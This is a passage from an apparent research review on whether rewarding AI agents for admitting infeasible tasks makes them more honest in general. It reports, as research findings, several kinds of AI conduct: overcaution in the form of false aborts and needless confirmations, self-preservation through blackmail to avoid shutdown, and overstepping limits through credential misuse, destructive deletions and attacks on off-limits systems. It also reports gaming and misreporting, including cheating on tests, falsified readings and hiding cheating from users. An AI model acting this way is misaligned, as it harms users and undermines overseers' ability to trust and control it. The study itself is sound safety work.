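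The spread was clearer in an experiment that used infeasible tasks. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) followed the method of *ImpossibleBench* and made the tests for 103 coding problems incorrect. Their model, Llama 3.3 70B, could score by exiting before the tests ran or by returning the expected answers directly. Its misconduct on unrelated evaluations rose in runs where it learned to cheat in these ways, while runs where it never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

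An abort reward could therefore help even if good conduct doesn't spread. If reporting earns more reward than cheating, the agent may never learn to cheat, which would leave less bad conduct to spread. Researchers could mistake this effect for a gain in honesty if they compared abort training only with ordinary training on the same vulnerable tasks. They would also need a third group, trained on tasks where neither cheating nor reporting is rewarded.

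### How much of the lesson stays with code

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict which questions would bring out misconduct by measuring how close each question was to the harmful training data in the original model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer questions drew more evil answers from the trained model. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect ordering. Each data point averaged up to 20 questions, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate.

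How far a lesson spreads also depends on its format. In one comparison, the training data had the assistant either state its odd taste in music in conversation or write a function called `preferred_music_style()` that returned the same sentence. The researchers also rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. Lessons given as advice caused more misalignment on ordinary questions than the same lessons given as code, and changing the format reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. If honest reporting spreads in a similar way, an agent that learns it from terminal sessions and test logs should apply it more readily in database work than in a conversation about a lease.

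Mixing in other training data can tie a lesson even more closely to its original format. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a dataset of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in a Python template. In another experiment, models were trained on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. They answered general questions normally, but sometimes gave harmful answers about fishing trips or the maritime industry.

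Infeasible coding tasks would also be a small part of a large training mixture, so the agent could learn to report infeasible tasks only when the work looks like code. A fair test outside coding should therefore present the same request in several formats. If an agent admits that a legal document is missing only when the request comes inside a code template, its behaviour has spread to law but still depends on the code format, which suggests little general honesty.

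### The argument from symmetry

The hopeful argument is that rewarding coding agents for reporting infeasible tasks would also make them more honest in legal work, research and conversation, without any training in those areas. If a model that learns to cheat on code behaves worse in general, the training must change something broader than its coding. Reporting an infeasible task is the honest alternative to cheating, so rewarding it should change the same thing in the opposite direction.

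In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to be helpful without teaching it to refuse anything. They then fine-tuned it on 500 helpful answers and 500 safe responses to one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal activity. The model became safer across many other kinds of request, including kinds they had filtered out of the training data. Even in the weakest result, unsafe responses fell by about 56 percentage points.

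However, the original model gave unsafe responses more than 90% of the time, so it had a lot of room to improve. A model can also score well on safety tests made up of harmful requests by becoming more likely to refuse requests of any kind, just as it can score well on a test without solvable tasks by quitting.

Wang and colleagues found a similar recovery in a model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the broad misalignment. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 training steps, so good examples from one domain improved conduct in others. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

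The most relevant evidence, from the same study, involves reinforcement learning on code. Wang and colleagues trained one version of o3-mini with a lax grader that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, and by the end of training it tried to cheat about 80% of the time. Another version, trained with a strict grader, almost never cheated. They then tested both models on infeasible tasks outside the training, asking questions that required tools the models didn't have. The cheating model became more likely to answer confidently anyway, while the strictly graded model became less likely to.

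So training on honest coding work seems to have improved the model's behaviour on another kind of infeasible task. The evidence comes from only one pair of training runs, though, and the strict grader did not reward reports. The test counted confident answers to impossible questions but did not measure whether the model had become more hesitant about questions it could answer. Neither version showed broad misalignment, which suggests the effect was much narrower than a change of character.

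The argument from symmetry is weaker for models that already behave well. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code or correct advice, its misalignment score started near zero and stayed there, so it could not show any improvement. This illustrates Marks's condition that honesty training needs some dishonesty to correct. Similarly, an agent that is already candid about missing documents or failed bookings has little room to improve in those settings, even if it still cheats on code.

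Good conduct may also be weaker evidence of character than bad conduct is. As a rough illustration, suppose training worked like an observer who infers an assistant's character from its actions and starts out 99% sure that it is decent. If a malicious assistant were 100 times as likely as a decent one to slip a security flaw into a user's code, seeing one example would lower the observer's confidence from 99% to about 50%. If a decent assistant were 1.5 times as likely as a malicious one to report honestly that a task is infeasible, seeing one such report would raise the confidence from 99% to only about 99.3%.

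The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry doesn't depend on their exact values. Decent assistants almost never sabotage code, but many kinds of assistant can report a missing file. If the report earns a reward, an agent that tries to please the grader will make it too, so the report is even weaker evidence of honesty.

The same reasoning suggests that a truthful report is better evidence of honesty when the agent could have scored higher by cheating, because the report is then harder to explain as an attempt to please the grader. An ordinary reward would train the agent not to report in such cases, but supervised examples could teach it to do so, as could a separate reward like the one OpenAI used for confessions.

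### What the prompt explains

The educational control showed that the same answer can teach a model different lessons depending on the request. Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. The trainer adds an instruction asking for an unwanted behaviour, trains the model on examples of that behaviour, and removes the instruction before people use the model.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers to math problems rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it after training, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. Similarly, telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, reward hacks and unpopular tastes, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

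In a separate study with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method against test gaming itself. When the training prompt asked the model to hard-code its solution to pass the tests, the model later cheated less on ordinary requests. They attribute this to the instruction already producing the behaviour, so that training changes the model's own tendencies less. Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection, although the relationship was noisy.

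Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, and results from reinforcement learning are mixed. Jose and Stastny told their model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. It cheated just as much, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues tried several such prompts with Olmo 7B and found no clear benefit. On the monitoring and framing tests, some of their highest rates of misconduct came from runs trained with these prompts.

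Inoculation can also leave a model prone to the unwanted behaviour when it sees the training prompt again. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for them. When they reused that prompt with unrelated questions, about 22% of the model's answers were misaligned if another model had generated the training examples, and about 12% if GPT-4.1 had generated them itself. In a different experiment, even prompts with the opposite meaning sometimes triggered the unwanted behaviour, apparently because they used similar words.

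Abort training may accidentally work like inoculation. If every training prompt includes the sentence "If the task cannot be done, report this and stop," an agent that reports a contradictory test is following an instruction. The training may then do little to change what the agent would do without that sentence. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have tested whether offering an abort option limits the spread of honest reporting. The same doubt applies to the study of unanswerable math problems, because its training prompts told models to say "I don't know" when they didn't know.

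The analogy is imperfect. An inoculation prompt requests a behaviour in every example, whereas an agent with an abort option must still decide whether the task is infeasible. Training could improve that judgement, and the improvement might carry over. The abort option also had only a small effect on Claude Opus 4.1 in *ImpossibleBench*, so training may still teach some models to report more reliably. However, the Spanish example involved a harmless habit, so the mechanism isn't limited to misconduct.

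A trainer could reduce the risk by offering the option in only some of the training tasks. The trainer could then compare agents trained with the option always present, sometimes present and never present, testing all of them without it. If the agents that always had the option in training reported honestly only when it was restored, they would have learned to follow an instruction. The test should also include prompts that mention stopping for another reason, such as a request to stop a server, in case similar words trigger false aborts.

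### Good conduct with reasons attached

Anthropic has studied how to make good conduct spread in models close to the ones it deploys. Its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional workplace dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to safety training that took place mostly in ordinary chat, without tools, and did not prepare the models well for acting on their own. This is another example of good lessons failing to carry over to a new format, here from chat to work with tools.

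To reduce misconduct, researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal. They had generated the scenarios to be much like the tests, yet misconduct on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new responses using a system prompt that encouraged the model to take ethics seriously, be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules, and deleted the prompt from the transcripts afterwards. The model resisted temptation in both sets of responses, but in the new set it explained more often why the tempting action would be wrong. Training on the best version of the new set reduced misconduct to about 3%.

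The next dataset looked much less like the tests. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma, perhaps with a chance to get around someone's oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice but takes no action and uses no tools. Training on this advice gave the following results.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misconduct on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
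| Test-like scenarios, right action only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About the same as 85 million test-like tokens |

Measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words, the advice matched the larger set of test-like data with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also did better on a broader automated assessment of misconduct, which is more informative about transfer because the training had not imitated its scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the risk of relying on test-like data. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios like those in the tests, where it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

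The presence of reasons may not fully explain the difference. In the final step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. The unrevised responses probably contained some reasoning too, so the quality and consistency of the reasoning seem to matter. "Reasoning" here means the explanation that the user sees, because Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the model's private thinking.

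Del Pinal and colleagues offer some independent support. They trained models to respond safely to a single kind of harmful request, using responses that followed one of several ethical theories. The habit of refusing spread beyond those requests, and the models' broader moral opinions also shifted. For example, a model trained on consequentialist responses, which judge actions by their results, became more likely to agree with consequentialist statements.

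The gap between 15% and 3% is worrying for abort training, because a reward that depends only on whether the agent correctly reported an infeasible task resembles the examples that showed the right action without the reasons. The agent might learn what to do about contradictory tests and missing packages but learn little about why it shouldn't mislead a user in other work.

It also matters which kind of reason the agent is rewarded for giving. A technical reason identifies the obstacle, such as two tests that require different outputs from the same function. An ethical reason explains why the agent should tell the user about the obstacle instead of rigging the result. The experiments at Anthropic support rewarding ethical reasons. A correct diagnosis is useful, but learning to give one won't necessarily make the agent more honest in tasks outside coding, such as booking travel.

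If training rewarded ethical explanations, a model would probably have to judge them, and the agent could learn to write explanations that score well without acting on them elsewhere. Jose and Stastny found a related gap between the views a model states and how later training affects its behaviour. They trained Llama on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then defended that view even when challenged, but when it learned to cheat, its behaviour elsewhere became worse than that of cheating models that had never been trained on the documents.

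Supervised examples could avoid some of this difficulty. A trainer could generate good reports with an abort option in the prompt, have a careful reviewer improve their explanations, and then delete the option before fine-tuning. The agent would learn to report without being offered the option, which would avoid the accidental inoculation. This approach borrows the method that worked for Anthropic, but no published experiment seems to have tried it with infeasible coding tasks.

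Most of the runs at Anthropic used supervised training. Kutasov and colleagues say the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning, but they give detailed figures mainly for the supervised runs. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of their ordinary safety conversations. Misconduct on the workplace tests fell faster with these additions, even though the tools were never useful. Varying the setting in which an agent reports infeasible tasks might therefore help the habit spread, even if the kinds of obstacle stay the same.

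They also warn that their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

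## What deployed coding models show

Most of the experiments described so far used small models or at most a few thousand training examples. GPT-5, a commercial model OpenAI released in August 2025, was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning that included an abort reward. It made far fewer false claims than its predecessor, o3, on tasks like those in its training. Its results on other impossible tasks are much less consistent, and so are those of its successors.

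### How OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit failure

To reduce the false claims that o3 had made about its work, OpenAI gave GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. The tasks came from three settings in which earlier models had been especially deceptive:

- Coding with an impediment. The agent lacked network access or hardware that the task required, for example, or the task was too large to finish.
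- Broken tools. The task required a tool such as a web browser, but the trainers had disabled it or made it return error codes. Earlier models had invented the information they couldn't look up.
- Missing content. The trainers removed something essential from the user's request, such as the image that a question was about. Earlier models had made up an answer or claimed to have finished the task.

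OpenAI describes no penalty for false aborts, so the threshold at which the reward favoured giving up is unknown.

OpenAI then compared the two models on four tests. The last column of the table gives the change in the odds, meaning the number of deceptive responses per honest one. In the bottom row, the odds are the number of abstentions per answer.

| Test | Closest training setting | o3 | GPT-5 | Change in the odds |
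|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses to coding tasks | Coding with an impediment | 47% | 17% | Fell about 4-fold |
| Deceptive responses with broken browsing tools | Broken tools | 61% | 11% | Fell about 13-fold |
| Deceptive responses to questions about a missing image | Missing content | 87% | 9% | Fell about 68-fold |
| Abstentions on unanswerable questions (AbstentionBench) | Missing content, in part | 44% | 53% | Rose about 1.4-fold |

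Scores improved most on the test with missing images, which is almost identical to OpenAI's example of a training task. They improved least on AbstentionBench, which Pan and colleagues also used and which resembles the training least. GPT-5 still failed to abstain on 47% of AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions. OpenAI reports only recall for this test, so even the rise of nine percentage points could reflect that GPT-5 is more willing to abstain on any question, answerable or not.

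Deception fell for 10 of the 11 types of impediment that OpenAI tested in coding tasks, but GPT-5 still responded deceptively to about one in six of these tasks.

SimpleQA, a separate test in the same document, shows how the models responded when they didn't know a fact. It asks short factual questions, which the models had to answer without searching the web. The percentages of right and wrong answers do not always add up to 100%, and the rest are presumably abstentions.

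| Model | Right | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

GPT-5 Thinking abstained on only about one in nine of the questions it failed to answer correctly, so learning to report a missing image didn't make it nearly as ready to report that it didn't know a fact. This is only mild evidence against a general gain in honesty, because a model can believe its wrong answer. The smaller model abstained far more than its predecessor and lost little accuracy. But the abort reward may not explain its caution, because OpenAI describes that reward only for the larger model and also worked separately on reducing factual errors.

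### Deception in ordinary conversations

The most direct evidence that GPT-5 improved outside the training tasks comes from conversations that were representative of real use and not designed around the training obstacles. OpenAI used a monitor to check the models' private reasoning in these conversations. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5.

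On an internal set of examples, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and that it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. Its flags may be less reliable in ordinary conversations if deception is rarer there. Wrong flags could hide part of the improvement as easily as exaggerate it. For example, if the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of each model's responses, its correct flags would have fallen from 3.8% to 1.1% of responses.

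The rate could also have fallen because GPT-5's reasoning revealed less about its behaviour. In evaluations that OpenAI added to the document in April 2026, however, monitors could on average infer more about GPT-5's behaviour from its reasoning than they could for o3, which makes this explanation less likely.

Deception became less common in every category OpenAI measured except one, in which the model chose not to cite sources although its system prompt required them, often because it had no relevant sources to cite. Citing sources that don't exist is a small infeasible task, and an honest model would tell the user that it couldn't do it.

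### Why the improvement is hard to attribute

GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides the abort reward. OpenAI also trained it to hallucinate less, flatter users less and follow instructions better. OpenAI reports no results for a version of GPT-5 trained without the abort reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement the reward caused.

The training also covered all three settings at once, so the tests with missing images and broken browsers mostly measure how well GPT-5 learned from direct training in those settings. They would have measured transfer from coding if OpenAI had trained one version only on coding with an impediment.

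*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* comes a little closer to a controlled comparison, because Apollo Research also tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5. OpenAI makes such versions with custom training so that safety training doesn't hide what a model can do. Apollo measured covert actions, in which a model misrepresents or conceals something its users or developers would consider important. One of its 24 test environments gives the model a measuring instrument and a tool for reporting readings to an auditor. Reporting the readings honestly could lead regulators to shut the organisation down.

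| Measure | o3 | GPT-5 | Helpful-only GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, average of 24 environments | 5.1% | 2.5% | 28.4% |
| False readings, with an ordinary goal | 0% | 3% | 93% |
| False readings, when told that only the goal matters | 1% | 21% | 99% |

The gap between the two versions of GPT-5 suggests that OpenAI's usual training prevents a great deal of deception. But the versions probably differ in much more than the abort reward, so the gap can't show what that reward contributed.

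The false readings count against the idea that GPT-5 learned general honesty. It could not both report the true reading and protect the organisation, so its goal was infeasible by honest means. GPT-5 did worse than o3 here, although o3 did worse on average. When told that only the goal mattered, GPT-5 also repeated the falsehood in an audit in 18% of runs. In a run with the milder wording, it invented a backup refrigerator to justify a false temperature.

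One possible explanation is that lying would have achieved the goal. In GPT-5's training tasks, no lie could supply the missing hardware or image, and the trainers knew these were missing. The model may have learned to admit when it cannot complete a task, but not to refuse a dishonest method that would work. Coding tasks with contradictory tests are a better check, since an agent can pass the tests by cheating.

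### Contradictory tests

*ImpossibleBench*, published two months after GPT-5's release, checks whether the training carried over to coding tasks with contradictory tests, which are not among OpenAI's examples of coding impediments. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests of existing problems. For SWE-bench, they kept an altered test only if both the human fix and the unchanged code failed it. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on what had failed. The instructions were to follow the written description, so any agent that passed must have cheated.

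The table gives cheating rates on problems with contradictory tests. Unlike SWE-bench, LiveCodeBench consists of short, self-contained programming problems.

| Problems | Instructions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Looser | 92% | Above 85% |
| LiveCodeBench | Stop and explain any flawed test | 1% | 33% |
| SWE-bench | Looser | 66% | Not given |
| SWE-bench | Stop and explain any flawed test | 54% | 49% |
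| SWE-bench | The same, with a phrase that ends the run | 9% | 12% |

On SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated about as often as o3, even though OpenAI had rewarded it for admitting failure in coding tasks. When the researchers changed one expected value in the tests instead of adding a contradiction, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time. Learning to admit failure when a network was missing or a task was too large apparently did not teach GPT-5 to do the same when it could rig the tests, even within coding.

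The results on short problems are more favourable. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on most of them under looser instructions, but when the prompt told them to stop and explain a flawed test, GPT-5 almost never cheated, while o3 still cheated on a third. The abort reward may have taught GPT-5 to stop when instructed to, which would fit the earlier suggestion that constant permission to abort teaches a model to follow an instruction. But GPT-5 is also better at following instructions in general, so the reward may not be the reason.

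OpenAI doesn't describe rewarding o3 for aborting tasks, yet o3 also cheated far less when it was given a phrase to end the run. Evidently, a model doesn't need that training to use an easy exit. Part of the drop could be because an agent that leaves early has fewer chances to cheat, but this is unlikely to explain most of it, since allowing repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate across all the tested models only from 33% to 38%.

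These rates measure only how often agents cheat. An agent counts as not cheating whether it explains the contradiction or submits failing code and falsely claims success, so the fall to 9% doesn't mean that GPT-5 reported the other 91% of problems.

Restraint can be narrow in Claude models too. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the SWE-bench problems under the strict prompt and 55% under a looser one. The newer Claude models that Zhong and colleagues tested cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. More than 79% of the cheating by Claude models was editing the tests, which the prompt explicitly forbade. GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating across several methods. Making the tests read-only therefore helped especially with Opus 4.1, but agents could still cheat in other ways. Hiding the tests stopped nearly all successful cheating, but agents also solved fewer ordinary problems.

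Real projects also include tasks unlike any in GPT-5's training settings. *Coding Agents Don’t Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) considers bug reports about faults that somebody has already fixed, where the right response is to leave the code alone. No tool is broken and nothing is missing, so an agent that has learned to look for obstacles might not notice that there is nothing to do.

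### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6

Apollo also has an Impossible Coding Task, which tests whether a model lies about completing a program that it cannot write. GPT-5's rate of covert actions on this task fell from 57% to 2.1% when Apollo adopted a stricter definition of a lie, although the model itself had not changed. Rates for different models are therefore comparable only if they were measured under the same definition.

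OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an Apollo test of whether models lie about completing an impossible coding task. GPT-5.5 lied in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex, a model specialised in coding. GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions in Apollo's other tests for covert behaviour. Dishonesty about impossible coding tasks can therefore get much worse without spreading to those other situations, so an improvement might be just as narrow.

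OpenAI does not explain the increase. Liang and colleagues found that training a model only on answerable problems could eliminate most of its abstention. Something similar might have happened here, but the models may differ in many other ways. A developer can't assume that if one model reports honestly, its successors will too.

The response to incomplete requests also changed outside coding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in health conversations, GPT-5.4 sought missing context much less than GPT-5.2, and lists this among the newer model's main weaknesses. Asking for a missing detail is often the right first response to an incomplete request, though it differs from reporting that a task is infeasible. OpenAI also checked realistic ChatGPT conversations for several behaviours it classes as deception, including unnecessary requests for confirmation, and concluded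 that GPT-5.4 was unlikely to cause very significant increases in them.

In ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, but it was less restrained in another setting. The 30% figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for which researchers had Sol rewrite the final replies in past conversations and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI used a lenient significance test and did not correct for the number of categories, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

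The same method showed that, in coding work inside OpenAI, Sol went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. The increase was in actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, though these remained rare. OpenAI suspects this is partly because Sol is more persistent at its highest reasoning settings. It also noticed that system prompts urging the model to keep going could make the problem worse.

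Two of OpenAI's examples began with an obstacle that Sol could have reported. In one, a user had authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines and ran a destructive clean-up on them without asking. It later acknowledged that the user might have lost work. In the other, a job couldn't read its files in cloud storage, and Sol searched hidden caches for login credentials, copied them to the machine and restarted the job. In a third example, which didn't involve an obstacle, Sol wrote in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified, knowing that it had not.

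Sol also concealed cheating from users in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's ImpossibleMLEBench consists of machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. In its private reasoning, Sol often described its strategy as cheating, then played this down or left it out of its message to the user. In some cases it took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 did to get past checks it expected.

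OpenAI reviewed cases in which monitors had missed deception and found another gap between Sol's reasoning and its reporting. In tasks with unreliable tools or impossible code, Sol recognised that its tools were unavailable but often treated the failure as temporary or planned to disclose it. Its final answer could still present unverified work as complete. Since Sol could already notice the obstacle, more training in diagnosis would not necessarily have helped. The finding also fits Sol's high cheating rate in the tests by Biyani and Dvijotham.

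### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes large improvements over Sol in reporting and restraint. Several of the tests were outside coding. In the table, the first three rows and the two that give only ratios compare the two models at maximum reasoning effort.

| Failure | Kind of behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries or bypasses an action that a safety reviewer has just refused | Restraint | 5% | 0% |
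| Looks for a way around a warning or an access restriction | Restraint | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks an off-limits system during a very hard hacking task | Restraint | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in workplace software | Restraint | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsifies data labels in a simulated research task (Apollo's test) | Honesty | 36% | 0.17% |
| Misrepresents its work in a coding task | Reporting | 4 times Astra's rate | Rate not given |
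| Fails to mention that its search tool was unavailable | Reporting | 10 times Astra's rate | Rate not given |

The tests with refused actions and access restrictions are the most useful for judging transfer. They begin just after a model has met a barrier in an office task, and OpenAI built them after Astra's training ended. Astra therefore showed restraint on tests it could not have trained on, though it still tried to get around almost a fifth of the access restrictions.

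These results can't show that training on coding tasks produced the improvement, because OpenAI changed Astra's training at every stage, from the initial data to the grading in reinforcement learning. It taught the model its written principles with a large and varied set of examples, some of them about common sense in agentic work. It also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many kinds of task. The results are better evidence that broad training can produce restraint in unfamiliar settings.

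For the hacking test, OpenAI selected especially difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must break into a designated system and retrieve a hidden string. It then placed a second copy of the string in nearby infrastructure that was easier to attack but outside the assignment. Sol often attacked that infrastructure, at a rate of 48% according to OpenAI's announcement of Astra. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs. In the other 98.7%, it avoided the shortcut but did not solve the problem, and OpenAI does not say how often it honestly reported failure.

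Astra may also have suspected that the task was deliberately impossible. When it reasoned about being graded in this test, it mostly considered that possibility. A model that recognises deliberately impossible tasks might behave better on them than on tasks that are impossible by accident.

The improvement was smaller in a simulation with more realistic tasks. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Its monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misconduct by Astra and 73 by Sol, but it flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked Astra to add fake users to a test workspace. When Astra was denied access through the normal route, it used an administrative connection to create them directly in the database. An honest agent would have told the user that the normal route was blocked and asked whether to go further.

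The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra's restraint in a harder setting, using simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. It sometimes noticed that the setting was simulated, so these results may overstate what it would do in reality. Astra often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, even when it had recognised them as automated.

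## Whether agents become too ready to stop

Most of the failures in deployed models happened because the agent carried on when it should have stopped. An abort reward could cause the opposite problem by teaching agents to give up on work they could have finished. Deployed models show little sign of this so far, but few studies count false aborts, and no published study seems to compare an agent trained with an abort reward to an otherwise identical one trained without it.

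### Four ways to stop

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the old log files on a server. The agent might leave the job unfinished in any of these ways:

- It reports that it can't delete the files, although it has permission and hasn't tried. This is a false abort.
- It asks whether the user really wants to delete the files, which the request already made clear. This is an unnecessary request for confirmation.
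- It empties one of the three log folders and announces that the job is done. This is early stopping with a claim of success.
- It finds that one folder also holds the only copy of some customer records, and asks before deleting them. This is a justified stop.

Rewarding an agent every time it reports that a task is infeasible would directly encourage false aborts. It would not reward the claim that all the folders are empty, which is the opposite of an honest report. A test that only counted unfinished jobs could not distinguish the four behaviours, so each needs its own measure.

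| Behaviour | A way to measure it | What could distort the count |
|---|---|---|
| False abort | Choose tasks that the agent usually solves when it can't abort, then offer the option and count its reports | Tasks beyond the agent's ability, where stopping loses nothing |
| Unnecessary confirmation | Answer each question with only "go ahead" and count how often the agent then finishes correctly | Questions about risky actions, where the permission itself matters |
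| Early stop with claimed success | Compare claims of completion with hidden checks, and record how much of its budget the agent had left | Honest mistakes late in a long attempt |
| Justified stop | Pair scenarios that differ only in whether the next action is harmful, and compare how often the agent stops | A test with only risky scenarios, where always stopping looks perfect |

### False aborts on solvable tasks

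*CURA* (2026), a system for agents that operate ordinary computer programs, gives the clearest count of false aborts. Before the agent starts work, a separate gate takes up to 20 turns to check whether the task is feasible. On a benchmark of 361 tasks, the gate refused 20 of the 27 infeasible tasks and none of the roughly 330 feasible ones, so the true rate of false refusals on similar tasks is probably below 1%. The gate ran out of turns on 14 tasks and treated them as feasible by default, which prevents false aborts but can let infeasible tasks through.

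The agent falsely claimed to have completed all seven infeasible tasks that passed the gate. These tasks cost 2.8 times as much as an average task, so the agent had done a lot of work before making the claim rather than quitting early.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested whether agents notice that they lack a necessary tool. They ran several models on solvable tasks, identified the tools that every successful run had used, and removed those tools. The prompt told agents to reply "STOP" and name the missing tool if they could not do the task. These are the results for five of the nine models, averaged over four collections of tasks.

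| Model | Wrongly continued on infeasible tasks | Completed solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 57.9% |

The two models that were best at stopping completed the fewest solvable tasks of the nine. False aborts, where a model stops on a task it could have solved, would produce this pattern, and a lack of skill is unlikely to explain why GPT-5.5 did worse than a model with 9 billion parameters. But Cheng and colleagues don't report false aborts separately, so the two models may have failed in other ways. Both come from OpenAI, which rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure, but they differ from the other models in too many ways to tell whether that reward caused the result.

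Agents seemed to do much better in pairs, with one model planning and another carrying out the plan. Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued on 57.8% of infeasible tasks when it worked alone, but on only 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. However, Cheng and colleagues ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks. For the combined score, they reused the second model's success rate from working alone on solvable tasks. A planner that rejected every task would therefore have got a perfect score on the infeasible ones without losing any credit on the solvable ones.

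Some of the supposedly infeasible tasks were solvable. Human checkers examined 283 and rejected 15, eight of them because another tool could do the same job. An agent that stopped on one of those eight would have made a false abort, but the benchmark would have scored it as correct.

Like the earlier studies of escalation tools and harnesses, these experiments show that instructions and control software can change how readily an agent gives up, but none of the experiments trained an agent to stop.

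### Letting agents quit risky tasks

Sometimes an agent should leave a feasible task unfinished because the next step could do harm. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note. The note contains two addresses, and a transfer to the wrong one would be irreversible, so the agent should stop and ask which to use.

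They tested 12 models on 144 simulated scenarios with similar risks, using three prompts. The first offered no way to quit, the second said the agent could quit at any time, and the third told it to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. The third prompt also told the agent not to quit if it could take a different action that was definitely safe, or could safely find out more. Qwen3-32B, one of the 12 models, scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The score changes in the table compare the third prompt with the first.

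| Model | Quit rate with a bare option | Quit rate with detailed instructions | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34% | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33% | 48% | +0.67 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

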